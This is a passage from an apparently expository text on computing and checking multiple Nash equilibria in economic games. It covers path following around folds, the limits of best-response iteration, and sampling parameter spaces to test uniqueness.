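In the first interval, $g$ stays inside the interval and its slope is below 0.2, so $g(p) = p$ has exactly one solution there. In the last interval, the slope is above 1.7, so there can be only one solution there too. The intervals above 0.6 mirror those below 0.4. The game therefore has exactly three equilibria, and this calculation is a proof if it is done with interval arithmetic.

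The method becomes slow near a fold. In the entry game with $a_1 = 3.43$ and $a_2 = 2.57$, the residual near the false solution is only 0.0025, so this simple test needs intervals narrower than that to discard the region. Exactly at a fold, the program can neither discard the box around the solution nor prove that it contains exactly one, so it never finishes. Adding unknowns slows the method even more, because halving every side of a box produces 2 boxes with one unknown and 1,024 with ten.

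For games with three or more players, Gambit combines this method with support enumeration. For each support, it divides the space of probabilities into cells until each cell contains at most one equilibrium.

Programs that need only one equilibrium can handle larger games. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, replace the nonlinear conditions in each region with linear bounds, and discard any region that these bounds show has no equilibrium. They first run a fast local solver, whose result lets the program discard more regions. The program found an equilibrium in all 96 test games, which had up to six players and six actions per player. Two earlier methods that guarantee a solution ran out of time after an hour on 77 and 76 of these games.

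Černý and colleagues avoided games with purely random payoffs because these are often easy to solve. As the number of actions grows, the probability that such a game has an equilibrium without randomisation approaches 63 per cent, and a program can find it by checking every combination of actions. Their program stops at the first equilibrium, so to list them all it would have to keep dividing every region it could not rule out.

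## What happens to an equilibrium as a parameter changes?

The methods so far solve a game at one set of parameter values. Economists usually also want to know how the equilibrium responds when a value changes, for example how a subsidy would affect entry. If the change is small, the Jacobian at the computed equilibrium gives the answer without solving the game again. If the change is large, the equilibrium may disappear before the parameter reaches its new value.

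### The derivative of an equilibrium

Write the equilibrium equations as $F(x, \theta) = 0$, where $x$ holds the unknowns and $\theta$ is a parameter. When $\theta$ changes slightly, $x$ has to change so that $F$ stays at zero. This requires

$$J\,\frac{dx}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dx}{d\theta} = -J^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}.$$

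By the implicit function theorem, if $F$ is smooth and the determinant of $J$ is not zero, there is exactly one solution near $x$ for each nearby value of $\theta$, and it changes at this rate. A program that used Newton's method already has $J$, so it can find the derivative by solving one more set of linear equations.

In the entry game, an increase in $a_1$ gives

$$\frac{dp_1}{da_1} = \frac{s_1}{1 - d^2s_1s_2}, \qquad \frac{dp_2}{da_1} = \frac{-d\,s_1s_2}{1 - d^2s_1s_2}, \qquad s_i = p_i(1-p_i).$$

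With $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $d = 1$, each firm enters with probability 0.599, and the derivatives of the two firms' entry probabilities with respect to $a_1$ are 0.255 and −0.061. If $a_1$ rises to 1.1, the predicted probabilities are 0.6244 and 0.5928. Solving the game again gives 0.6241 and 0.5929.

When a game has several equilibria, each has its own derivative. With $a_1 = a_2 = 3$ and $d = 6$ they are:

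| Equilibrium | $dp_1/da_1$ | $dp_2/da_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.929, 0.071) | 0.078 | −0.031 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| (0.071, 0.929) | 0.078 | −0.031 |

At the equilibrium (0.5, 0.5), firm 1 enters less often when entry becomes more profitable for it. If $a_1$ rises by 0.01, firm 2's probability of entry rises by 0.003, which lowers firm 1's expected payoff by 0.018, more than the rise in $a_1$ adds. A researcher who looked only for symmetric equilibria would therefore report an effect with the opposite sign to the one at the other two equilibria.

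Both formulas divide by the determinant of $J$, and where it is zero, the equilibrium has no derivative. This is rare for a game picked at random. Doraszelski and Escobar (2009), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, prove that almost all games played over time have a finite number of Markov perfect equilibria, each isolated from the others. But as a parameter changes, a game can pass through one of the exceptions, and the entry game must do so whenever its number of equilibria changes.

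### A fold in the entry game

Set $a_1 = 3 + t$, $a_2 = 3 - t$ and $d = 6$, so that a higher $t$ favours firm 1. Because $a_1 + a_2 = d$, every equilibrium has $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, and the single remaining equation is $p = L(6p - 3 + t)$, where $p$ is firm 1's probability. There is no formula for $p$, but there is one for $t$:

$$t = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - 6p + 3.$$

We can therefore draw the whole curve of equilibria by choosing values of $p$ and computing $t$ for each. As $p$ rises from 0, $t$ rises to 0.415 at $p = 0.211$, falls to −0.415 at $p = 0.789$, and then rises again. The game has three equilibria for $t$ between −0.415 and 0.415 and one outside that range, with a fold at each end of the range.

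Along this curve, the derivative is $dp/dt = s/(1 - 6s)$ with $s = p(1-p)$. On the branch where firm 1 rarely enters, it is 0.11 at $t = 0$, 1.1 at $t = 0.4$ and 2.0 at $t = 0.41$, and it grows without limit towards the fold. Linear extrapolation is inaccurate near the fold. Starting from $p = 0.176$ at $t = 0.40$, it gives $p = 0.198$ at $t = 0.42$, where the only equilibrium is $p = 0.960$.

### Sweeping up and sweeping down

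To graph an equilibrium against a parameter, researchers often change the parameter in small steps and start the solver each time from the last solution. This saves time because the last solution is usually close to the next one, but near a fold the next one can be far away.

The table gives $p_1$ for two such sweeps in steps of 0.1, with the firms taking turns to respond. One sweep goes up from $t = -1$, and the other goes down from $t = 1$.

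| $t$ | Going up | Going down |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| −0.4 | 0.041 | 0.824 |
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.929 |
| 0.4 | 0.176 | 0.959 |
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.964 |

The upward sweep jumps between 0.4 and 0.5, and the downward sweep jumps between −0.4 and −0.5. From either sweep alone, the equilibrium would seem to be unique but to have a sudden jump. Where the two sweeps find different equilibria, the game must have at least two. A second sweep therefore tests for multiple equilibria and only doubles the computing time.

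Agreement between the upward and downward sweeps is much weaker evidence of a single equilibrium than disagreement is of several. Neither sweep finds the middle equilibrium, because best-response iteration moves away from it. The sweeps can also agree because their range is too narrow to reach a fold. For example, an upward sweep along the lower branch from $t = -0.3$ to $0.3$ finds probabilities rising from 0.046 to 0.124, and the sweep back down finds the same values, although the game has three equilibria throughout this range.

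### Following the path around a fold

A sweep fails at a fold because it insists on raising $t$. Path following treats $t$ as another unknown and measures progress by the distance travelled along the curve, $\ell$, so $t$ can go backwards. Differentiating the equilibrium equation along the curve gives $(1-6s)\,p' - s\,t' = 0$, where a prime means the rate of change with $\ell$. One solution is

$$p' = s, \qquad t' = 1 - 6s,$$

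and the program rescales this direction to length 1. The ratio $p'/t'$ becomes infinite at a fold, but $p'$ and $t'$ themselves do not. The value of $t'$ just passes through zero and changes sign.

Each step has three parts:

1. The predictor moves a chosen distance from the current point in this direction.
2. The corrector applies Newton's method to return from the predicted point to the curve.
3. If the corrector needs many rounds or fails, the program shortens the step. If it converges at once, the next step can be longer.

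The corrector needs one more equation than the sweep, because $t$ is now unknown. A common choice restricts the search to the line that passes through the predicted point at right angles to the step.

At $t = 0.4$, $p = 0.1757$, just before the fold, the direction of the curve is 0.741 in $p$ and 0.672 in $t$. A step of length 0.05 predicts $p = 0.2127$ and $t = 0.4336$. This value of $t$ is beyond the fold, so no equilibrium is nearby. The corrector moves to $(p, t) = (0.2309, 0.4135)$, then $(0.2338, 0.4103)$ and $(0.2339, 0.4102)$. The last point is on the curve past the fold, where $t'$ is negative, so the next step lowers $t$ and leads towards the middle equilibrium.

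A step of length 0.1 is too long, because the right-angled line then meets the curve only at $p = 0.892$, on the branch where firm 1 usually enters. A program that accepted this point would skip the stretch of the curve in between.

With several unknowns, the predictor solves a system with one more unknown than equations. *A User's Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games Using the Homotopy Method* (Borkovsky, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2010) gives the general form of the direction, in which each component is, up to sign, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives with one column removed. The method works if the equations are smooth and this matrix, which includes the column for the parameter, has full rank at every solution. The solutions then form smooth curves. Some are closed loops, and the others can end only at the limits of the parameter range or run off to infinity.

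Smoothness fails in models where a firm can stop investing or producing. In the earlier Cournot game, firm 2's output falls by two thirds of a unit for each unit of extra cost until the cost reaches 5.5, and is zero after that. The path has a kink at 5.5, and a program that follows tangents can leave it there. Borkovsky and colleagues use a reformulation by Zangwill and Garcia, which introduces a new unknown $\zeta$. Let $g$ be the slope of firm 2's profit and set

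$$q_2 = \max(0, -\zeta)^3, \qquad g + \max(0, \zeta)^3 = 0.$$

If $\zeta$ is negative, the firm produces and the slope of its profit is zero. If $\zeta$ is positive, the firm produces nothing and the slope is negative. As the cost rises from 4 to 7, the solution moves from $\zeta = -1$ to $\zeta = 1.14$ and passes smoothly through zero. This version does not alter the equilibrium, unlike the smoothed Fischer–Burmeister function.

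### Equilibria that are not on the path

Path following finds every equilibrium on the curve it follows, but the game may have others elsewhere. Suppose the parameter is $d$ instead of $t$, with $a_1 = d/2 + 0.1$ and $a_2 = d/2 - 0.1$. At $d = 0$ the game has one equilibrium, with $p_1 = 0.525$. Following it up to $d = 6$ leads to $p_1 = 0.939$ without meeting a fold. The game at $d = 6$ also has equilibria with $p_1 = 0.083$ and $p_1 = 0.450$. These two lie on a separate curve that begins at a fold at $d = 4.74$, so following the first curve would not find them, however carefully it is done.

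Varying $t$ instead of $d$ finds two other equilibria at $d = 6$ and $t = 0.1$. With $d$ fixed, the path starts at the equilibrium already found, and $t$ falls from 0.1. The path turns back at $t = -0.415$, passes through $t = 0.1$ at $p_1 = 0.450$, turns again at $t = 0.415$, and passes through $t = 0.1$ a third time at $p_1 = 0.083$.

If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both exactly $d/2$, the two curves join. At $d = 4$ the equilibrium (0.5, 0.5) splits into three, and the matrix of derivatives loses rank because changing $d$ has no effect on either equation there. A path follower that starts at $d = 3$ will usually continue along (0.5, 0.5) and miss the other two branches. Games with identical players often have such branching points, and a small difference between the players removes them.

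### Learning and forgetting: the equations

*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite, 2010) uses path following on a much larger game. Two firms compete on price over infinitely many periods. Each firm has a stock of know-how between 1 and 30, and more know-how means lower costs. One buyer arrives per period and buys from one of the firms. The seller gains a unit of know-how, but each firm may also lose a unit by chance.

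The model's two main parameters are the progress ratio $\rho$ and the forgetting rate $\delta$. Each doubling of know-how multiplies a firm's unit cost by $\rho$ up to level 15, after which the cost stays constant. With $\rho = 0.75$, a firm at level 15 has about a third of a beginner's cost. A firm with know-how $e$ loses one level of know-how with probability $1 - (1-\delta)^e$. With $\delta = 0.03$, that probability is 3 per cent at level 1 and 37 per cent at level 15, so a leading firm has to keep selling to stay ahead.

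The game's state is the pair of know-how levels, $e = (e_1, e_2)$. Besanko and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria that are symmetric, meaning that firm 2 behaves as firm 1 would with the two levels swapped. It is then enough to find one firm's price $p(e)$ and value $V(e)$ in each state. The probability that the firm makes the sale is $D = L(p' - p)$, where $p'$ is the rival's price. Let $W_1$ be the firm's expected value in the next period if it makes the sale, and $W_2$ its expected value if the rival does. Each is an average of $V$ over up to four states, because either firm may or may not forget. The two equations for each state are

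$$V = D\,(p - c) + \beta\,\big(D\,W_1 + (1-D)\,W_2\big),$$

$$(1-D)\,\big(p - c + \beta\,(W_1 - W_2)\big) = 1,$$

where $c$ is the firm's unit cost and $\beta = 1/1.05$ is the discount factor.

The first is a Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to this period's expected profit plus the discounted value of what follows. The second is the first-order condition for the price. The term in $\beta$ is the future benefit of winning this sale, and without it the condition has the same form as the earlier single seller's. The larger this benefit is, the lower the price, and a firm may sell below cost to gain know-how or to keep its rival from gaining it.

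There are 900 states, so the system has 1,800 equations and 1,800 unknowns. The equations for different states depend on each other, because know-how can go up and down and the game can return to a state it has left.

### What the paths showed

Besanko and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique at $\delta = 0$ and at $\delta = 1$. At $\delta = 0$ know-how never falls, and at $\delta = 1$ it never rises, so the game cannot return to a state it has left. They therefore knew where the path from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$ started and ended, and they followed it for each of 100 evenly spaced values of $\rho$ from 0.01 to 1.

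For many parameter values the path folds back on itself. A fairly large region of the parameter space has three equilibria, and some points have as many as nine. Multiple equilibria are most common with $\rho$ above 0.7 and $\delta$ below 0.1, which are roughly the values that empirical studies find. The differences between equilibria are economically important, since two equilibria at the same parameter values can lead to different degrees of market concentration in the long run.

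If several equilibria exist after a policy change, the model alone does not determine which one the firms will play. Borkovsky and colleagues suggest using the set of equilibria to bound the possible outcomes. If the set is incomplete, however, the outcome of a missing equilibrium may lie outside those bounds.

Borkovsky and colleagues also timed the computation of one path, for $\rho = 0.75$, on a 1 GHz processor. A program that stored only the nonzero entries of the Jacobian needed 1,579 steps and 88 minutes. The same method with the full Jacobian took almost 23 hours. About a third of the 1,579 steps were at values of $\delta$ below 0.03, where the path bends most. The method got stuck at $\delta = 0.096$ and reached its limit of 10,000 steps when derivatives were approximated by small differences instead of computed from exact formulas. Another method, whose predictor does not use the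 Jacobian, finished in 2,197 steps with either kind of derivative.

### Equilibria that the standard algorithm cannot reach

The most common way to solve such games has been an algorithm that Pakes and McGuire published in 1994. It starts with a guess for the prices and values in every state. In each state it computes the firm's best price against the rival's current price, given the current values, and then updates the value of that state. It repeats this until the prices and values settle. The algorithm is best-response iteration that also updates values, and nobody has proved that it converges in general.

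Besanko and colleagues proved that the algorithm cannot find some equilibria from any ordinary starting point. If $\delta$ falls as the path passes through an equilibrium, the algorithm moves away from that equilibrium, with or without damping.

The reason involves the determinant that also appears in the index argument. Let $G$ be the mapping for one round of the algorithm and $M$ its matrix of derivatives at an equilibrium. The equilibrium solves $x - G(x) = 0$, a system with Jacobian $I - M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Along the path, the rate of change of $\delta$ is proportional to $\det(I - M)$. This determinant is positive at $\delta = 0$, where the equilibrium is unique, and changes sign at each fold, so it is negative wherever the path runs backwards.

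If $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $M$, then

$$\det(I - M) = (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)\cdots$$

Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair contributes a positive factor, so the product can be negative only if some real eigenvalue is larger than 1. Damping cannot bring such an eigenvalue below 1. For example, the middle equilibrium of the entry game has an eigenvalue of 1.5 and a determinant of −1.25. Updating the unknowns in turn doesn't help either, because it leaves the determinant unchanged. In the entry game, this gives a single nonzero eigenvalue of $1.5^2 = 2.25$, and $1 - 2.25$ is again −1.25.

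A path that crosses a given value of $\delta$ three times runs backwards at one of the crossings, so the algorithm can find at most two of the three equilibria. If there are nine, it can find at most five. When there are several equilibria, the largest share it can find is between a half and two thirds, however many starting points the researcher tries. It may also miss some equilibria where the path runs forwards, since an eigenvalue below −1 makes an undamped iteration unstable.

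A multi-start search with this algorithm therefore violates the earlier rule of thumb's assumption that each equilibrium attracts some share of the starts. Newton's method can converge to equilibria that this algorithm misses, but with 1,800 unknowns it may need a starting point very close to the solution.

An equilibrium that is unstable under iteration can still be a plausible description of real firms, because the algorithm's rounds are steps in a calculation and firms in the model do not adjust this way. A researcher who wants to dismiss the equilibria that iteration cannot reach needs an argument based on a theory of how players learn or coordinate.

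### Closed loops and crisscrossing

For some values of $\rho$, Besanko and colleagues also found closed loops of equilibria that never touch the main path. A program can trace a loop only after finding one equilibrium on it, and no method is guaranteed to find one, so the count of nine is a lower bound.

They partly addressed this by crisscrossing the parameter space. Starting from equilibria on the paths in $\delta$, they held $\delta$ fixed and followed new paths in $\rho$. Equilibria on the main path at one value of $\rho$ can be on a loop at another, as if a bend in the path had pinched off. A path in $\rho$ can therefore lead onto the loop, and a new path in $\delta$ can then trace it out. Similarly, in the entry game above, a path in $t$ reaches the two equilibria that the path in $d$ misses. The method still misses any equilibrium that no combination of these paths connects to the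 known ones.

Crisscrossing also checks the numerical work. If a path in $\rho$ reaches a point that is missing from the paths already traced in $\delta$, either there is a loop or an earlier run jumped from one path to another. Borkovsky and colleagues warn of such jumps, which happen when a step is too long and two paths lie close together.

### Paths that lead to one equilibrium

Path following can also help when the researcher has no equilibrium to start from. As with polynomial systems, the program starts from an easier game with an obvious solution. Only the end of the path is an equilibrium of the game the researcher wants to solve.

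sGameSolver, a free Python package, does this for games with finitely many states and actions. One of its two methods starts with players who choose every action with equal probability and makes them gradually more sensitive to payoffs. The intermediate points are quantal response equilibria, in which players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. In the example in its documentation, a random game with 64 states, two players and four actions each, the program followed the path in 247 steps and 15 seconds. The game has 512 probabilities and 128 values to find.

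The run returns one equilibrium but does not show how many exist. The package's other method, the logarithmic tracing procedure, can be used to search for several, but the package's developers consider the first method more robust.

Dang, Herings and Li (2022), in *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, add a logarithmic term to each payoff that keeps every probability above zero, then shrink that term to zero. This traces a path that can start from any set of strategies, and they prove that it leads to an equilibrium in every finite game with discounting. Their method was more than three times as fast as an older path method. It also solved all of their test games, including some on which PATH, a widely used solver for complementarity problems, failed. Different starting points may lead to different equilibria, so repeated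 runs amount to a multi-start search, with the usual limits.

### Games that move in one direction

If a game can never return to a state it has left, the researcher can solve it backwards and may not need a path. *Recursive Lexicographical Search* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) calls a game directional if some part of its state moves only one way, whatever the players do. Examples include the earlier game in which costs only fall, patent races, and chess, where the number of pieces never rises.

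Their method also works backwards, one stage at a time, and treats each stage as a small game. If some stage games have several equilibria, the researcher picks one in each, and every combination of picks gives an equilibrium of the whole game.

The search steps through all these choices the way a car's odometer counts. Each digit stands for a state and shows which of its equilibria the program has chosen. When a digit changes, the program recalculates only the stages that depend on it. The number of values a digit can take may also change, because a different choice in a late stage alters the payoffs in earlier ones and may create or remove equilibria there.

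Iskhakov and colleagues apply this to two firms that compete on price and can pay to adopt the cheapest technology available, which improves over time. Adopting it lets a firm leapfrog its rival. They prove that when both firms move at once, and investment costs have no random part, each stage game has 1, 3 or 5 equilibria, and they calculate all of them exactly. These are the totals for the whole game when the firms move at the same time:

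| Cost levels | Equilibria | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 127 | 0.008 s |
| 4 | 46,707 | 0.33 s |
| 5 | 192,736,405 | 45 min |

The game with five cost levels has only 55 states. Most equilibria in such games are asymmetric, and the usual iteration typically could not find even one symmetric equilibrium. But the equilibrium is unique if only one firm at a time can invest and the technology is certain to improve in every period.

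This game also shows that path following can miss many equilibria. Suppose each firm's investment cost has a random part, and the parameter is the size of that part. When it is large, the game has one equilibrium. As it shrinks towards zero, the path from that equilibrium branches repeatedly, and many new paths appear that don't connect to it. Iskhakov and colleagues recommend following paths within each stage game, which has few equilibria, and using their search to combine the results.

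The search time is proportional to the number of equilibria, so the search is fast when there are few. Iskhakov and colleagues have solved games in which firms take turns and there are several million states. But the method guarantees a complete list only if the researcher can find all the equilibria of each stage game. It is also of little help with games in which the state can move both ways, such as models where firms enter and leave a market, or the learning-and-forgetting game for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

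## How can uniqueness be checked over a whole range of parameter values?

Researchers rarely know a model's parameters exactly, so they often want to claim that the equilibrium is unique throughout a range of values. Solving the game at points chosen on a grid or at random gives evidence about the values in between, but it can't prove uniqueness there because it tests only finitely many points. A few methods prove a result for a whole region, but only in small models.

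### A region with a known boundary

The entry game with $a_1 = a_2 = a$ is a useful test case because its region of multiple equilibria has a formula. The game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, $p = L(a - d\,p)$. At that equilibrium, the determinant of the Jacobian is $1 - d^2s^2$, with $s = p(1-p)$. If $s > 1/d$, the determinant is negative, so other equilibria must exist by the index argument.

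If $s$ is smaller than $1/d$, there are no asymmetric equilibria. At an asymmetric equilibrium, subtracting one firm's condition from the other's shows that the average height of the logistic bell curve between two points is $1/d$. That average is larger than the geometric mean of the heights at the two points, $\sqrt{s_1s_2}$, so the determinant $1 - d^2s_1s_2$ is positive. The determinant is also positive at the symmetric equilibrium, so the signs would add up to more than 1, when they must add up to exactly 1.

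The boundary is therefore at $p(1-p) = 1/d$, which gives

$$p = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4/d}}{2}, \qquad a = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + d\,p.$$

There is no such $p$ when $d$ is below 4, the earlier threshold for uniqueness. For larger $d$ the formula gives these ranges:

| $d$ | Three equilibria when $a$ is between |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.81 and 3.69 |
| 5 | 0.42 and 4.58 |
| 6 | −0.05 and 6.05 |
| 8 | −0.59 and 8.59 |

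### Grids

A grid can miss multiple equilibria even if the search at every grid point is perfect. In the earlier example with $a_1 = 3 + t$, $a_2 = 3 - t$ and $d = 6$, there is one equilibrium at each of the grid points $t = -1.5$, $-0.5$, $0.5$ and $1.5$, but there are three for $t$ between −0.415 and 0.415. The solutions at the grid points do not reveal the other equilibria. At $t = 0.5$ the determinant is 0.96, far from zero, because the other two equilibria appear in a different part of the strategy space.

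The result also depends on how the grid lines up with the region. Suppose $d = 6$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ each range from −2 to 8. Three equilibria exist in a thin strip along the diagonal $a_1 = a_2$, which covers 5.9 per cent of the square. Four designs give these results:

| Design | Points with three equilibria |
|---|---|
| Grid with $a_1$ at −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and $a_2$ at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 of 25 |
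| Grid with both at −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3 of 25 |
| 25 random draws | none in 22 per cent of attempts |
| 1,000 random draws | usually between 44 and 74 |

The first grid never comes close enough to the diagonal, and the second always includes it and overstates the share.

A coarse grid can also hide how an equilibrium changes. *Learning Parameterized Families of Games* (2023) follows an approximate equilibrium of a five-strategy game as the number of players rises from 50 to 100. It notes that solving the game only at 50, 75 and 100 players would give an incomplete picture, particularly between 50 and 75.

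If one grid point has a single equilibrium and its neighbour has three, bisection can locate the boundary between them. In the symmetric game with $d = 5$, there is one equilibrium at $a = 0$ and three at $a = 1$. The midpoint 0.5 has three, 0.25 has one and 0.375 has one. Ten steps locate the boundary at 0.42 to within 0.001. Bisection finds only boundaries that lie between grid points with different numbers of equilibria.

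### Random draws and the 3/n rule

The formula for the chance that a multi-start search misses an equilibrium also works for parameter values. If the game has several equilibria in a share $q$ of the sampled region, the chance that $n$ independent random draws all miss that part is 5 per cent when $q$ is about $3/n$. A researcher who finds no second equilibrium in 1,000 draws can say with 95 per cent confidence that multiplicity affects less than 0.3 per cent of the region. Doctors use the same rule for complications that have not occurred in a series of operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the rule for series of more than 30 patients and warn that a complication missing from a series may still happen.

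The rule assumes that the search at each draw would have found a second equilibrium if one existed. If the search finds one only with probability $c$, the bound rises to $3/(cn)$. In an earlier version of the entry game, best-response iteration from 100 random starts missed the third equilibrium 36 per cent of the time. If that were typical, $c$ would be 0.64 and the bound would be $4.7/n$. If the search cannot reach any second equilibrium, $c$ is zero, and no number of draws gives a bound.

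A correct upper bound on the share of parameter values with several equilibria can be of little use if the values that matter fall within that share. Suppose a researcher samples the symmetric entry game with $a$ between −1 and 9 and $d$ between 0 and 4.1. Three equilibria exist in only 0.2 per cent of that region, so 1,000 draws have a 13 per cent chance of missing that part entirely. The researcher could then correctly report a share below 0.3 per cent. But if $d$ is estimated from data to be about 4.05, the relevant games are those with $d$ near 4.05, where 9 per cent of the values of $a$ give three equilibria.

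The share also depends on the region the researcher samples. Extending the region to values of $d$ near zero adds games with one equilibrium and lowers the share, even though the games at the values of interest are the same.

### Spreading the points evenly

Random draws leave clusters and gaps, which several sampling designs reduce. Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each parameter into $n$ equal parts and places exactly one of the $n$ points in each part. A Halton sequence is built by writing the whole numbers in some base, reversing their digits and putting them after the point. Base 2 gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 for the first parameter, and base 3 gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, 7/9 for the second. Each new point falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. With six parameters, a grid of 100 million points has only about 21 different values of each parameter, while a Halton sequence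 of that length has 100 million.

The $3/n$ rule assumes independent draws, so it does not strictly apply to such points. They instead come with a limit on the size of the largest box that contains none of them. *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points* (2009) shows that any $n$ points leave an empty box that fills at least $1/(n+1)$ of the region. For a close relative of the Halton sequence, no empty box fills more than $4/n$ of the region with two parameters, or $73{,}920/n$ with six. With six parameters and 1,000 points, that limit is larger than the whole region, so it guarantees nothing.

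The guarantee is also weak for thin regions, because they contain only small boxes. The largest box inside the diagonal strip of the entry game covers 0.7 per cent of the square, so it takes about 580 points to be certain of hitting it. About 50 random draws are enough to hit the strip with 95 per cent probability.

Another approach uses the first results to choose the next points. *Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems* (Talabis, Mendoza and Hernandez, 2026) does this to find chemical reaction networks with several equilibria, which is the same mathematical problem. The method starts with a Latin hypercube sample and trains a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict which parameter values give several equilibria. Later rounds sample more heavily where the predicted score is high, and eventually near the predicted boundary.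 In two biochemical models, this found substantially more cases than the same number of evenly spread points. The method is good for finding multiple equilibria, but because it samples unevenly, the share of sampled points with several equilibria no longer estimates their share of the region.

*Polynomial Superlevel Set Representation of the Multistationarity Region of Chemical Reaction Networks* (Sadeghimanesh, 2020) compares three methods on a model of a self-regulating gene with two free parameters. The first, an exact algebraic method, draws the boundary between parameter values with one solution and those with three. The second solved the model at 1,000 random points in 365 seconds and found three solutions at 114 of them. The third divided the rectangle of parameter values into 100 cells, solved the model at ten random points in each and recorded the average number of solutions, which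 took 362 seconds. An average between 1 and 3 means that the boundary crosses the cell. In the entry game with $d = 5$, the average for $a$ between 0 and 1 is 2.16, so a boundary lies in that interval. Such averages are useful when a parameter is known only roughly, since its true value may lie on the other side of a nearby boundary.

### One hundred million entry games

The largest search of this kind for a game is by Blevins and Jeong, published in October 2026. Their model of two firms that enter and leave a market at random moments has six parameters:

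- the yearly profit of a monopolist, from 0 to 5
- the loss of profit when the rival is also active, from 0 to 5
- the cost of entry, from 0 to 5
- the payment a firm receives when it leaves, from 0 to 5
- the discount rate, from 1 to 50 per cent a year
- the average number of chances to move per year, from 0.001 to 5

The search covered 100 million parameter vectors drawn from a Halton sequence. For each one, it ran Newton's method on the eight equilibrium equations from 5,000 starting points. Six were fixed in advance, including zero and the values that the firms would have if the market never changed. Another 500 were symmetric between the firms, and the remaining 4,494 were spread over a box that provably contains every equilibrium. Whenever the solver found an asymmetric equilibrium, the program swapped the firms to obtain its mirror image. The search made over 500 billion Newton runs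 and took 37.9 hours on one 48-core machine.

Three checks could extend the search at a parameter vector:

1. The number of equilibria found is even. The signs in the index argument add up to 1, which is possible only with an odd number of equilibria.
2. None of the equilibria found is symmetric, although a game between identical firms should have a symmetric one.
3. The search has found only one equilibrium, and it is unstable under iteration. This usually means that a stable pair is missing.

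If any of these occurred, the program added 2,500 starting points, and did so again if the problem remained.

In a symmetric game, the odd-number check can miss asymmetric equilibria. They come in mirror-image pairs, so a search that misses a whole pair still finds an odd number. In the entry game with $a_1 = a_2 = 3$ and $d = 6$, a search that finds only (0.5, 0.5) passes the first two checks and fails the third, because (0.5, 0.5) is unstable. If the symmetric equilibrium is stable, a search that finds nothing else passes all three. In their model, Blevins and Jeong found 1,740 games with five equilibria in which the symmetric one is stable. They call an equilibrium unique if their search found only one.

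The results were:

| Equilibria found | Share of parameter vectors | Number of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.69% | about 96.7 million |
| 3 | 3.30% | about 3.3 million |
| 5 | 0.0019% | 1,884 |
| 7 | below 0.0001% | 12 |

In one remaining case the search found no equilibrium, although at least one must exist. A search of one million vectors would have had about an 89 per cent chance of finding no game with seven equilibria.

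The overall share of 96.69 per cent is a poor guide to the games that economists usually study. The search found multiple equilibria in 16 per cent of cases where a monopolist makes a profit but two firms would lose money, the discount rate is at most 5 per cent, and there is at least one chance to move every ten years on average. Given the sampled ranges, only about 4 per cent of the vectors lie in this region, so it hardly affects the overall figure.

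Multiple equilibria are more common when competition is strong, entry is expensive and a firm recovers little on leaving. Each firm then stays only if it expects the other to leave, and being in the market is hard to reverse, so it acts as a commitment to stay. Multiple equilibria are also most common when firms move at an intermediate frequency. If firms rarely move, they hardly react to each other, and if they move very often, neither can commit to staying.

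The search also tests the theorems that Blevins and Jeong proved about this model, and it found no second equilibrium where either theorem guarantees uniqueness. The inequality in the general theorem requires a high discount rate. Relaxing it by a factor of two would still produce no errors in the sample, but would raise the theorem's coverage only from 1.0 to 1.9 per cent of the cases in which the search found one equilibrium. Relaxing it by a factor of ten would raise coverage to 6.5 per cent, but would wrongly predict uniqueness for 60,365 parameter vectors.

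The second theorem requires that firms recover the whole cost of entry when they leave. Without that requirement, the theorem's inequality alone would cover 95.9 per cent of the unique cases, but it would also wrongly predict uniqueness at 1.8 million parameter vectors. So for most of the games in which the search found one equilibrium, the search is the only evidence of uniqueness.

### When uniqueness is wrongly assumed

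Blevins and Jeong also measure the effect of wrongly assuming that the equilibrium is unique. Of the games with several equilibria, 99.49 per cent have two stable asymmetric equilibria and one unstable symmetric one. The two stable equilibria are mirror images, so they differ only in which firm is usually active. In the typical case, firm 1 is active about 81 percentage points more of the time in one than in the other.

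In a simulation, they generated data on 200 markets over 25 years from one of the stable equilibria, and estimated the parameters 500 times. The estimator that assumes uniqueness solves the game once for each trial set of parameters, starting from values that are the same for both firms. Newton's method preserves this symmetry at every step, so it can find only the symmetric equilibrium. These are the true parameters and the average estimates:

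| Parameter | True value | Estimate assuming uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's profit | 2 | 1.10 |
| Loss from competition | 4 | 3.67 |
| Entry cost | 2 | 2.88 |

The estimator gave the wrong equilibrium in all 500 runs. When the data came from the unstable equilibrium instead, the same estimator was accurate, but only because its solver happens to find that equilibrium. An estimator that starts from the observed frequencies of entry and exit avoids this problem, because those frequencies depend on which equilibrium the firms are playing. It identified the right equilibrium in at least 99.6 per cent of runs in both cases. Iterating that estimator to convergence helped with data from the stable equilibrium, but with data from the unstable one it led to the wrong equilibrium every time and estimated the loss from competition at 3.21, compared with the true value of 4.

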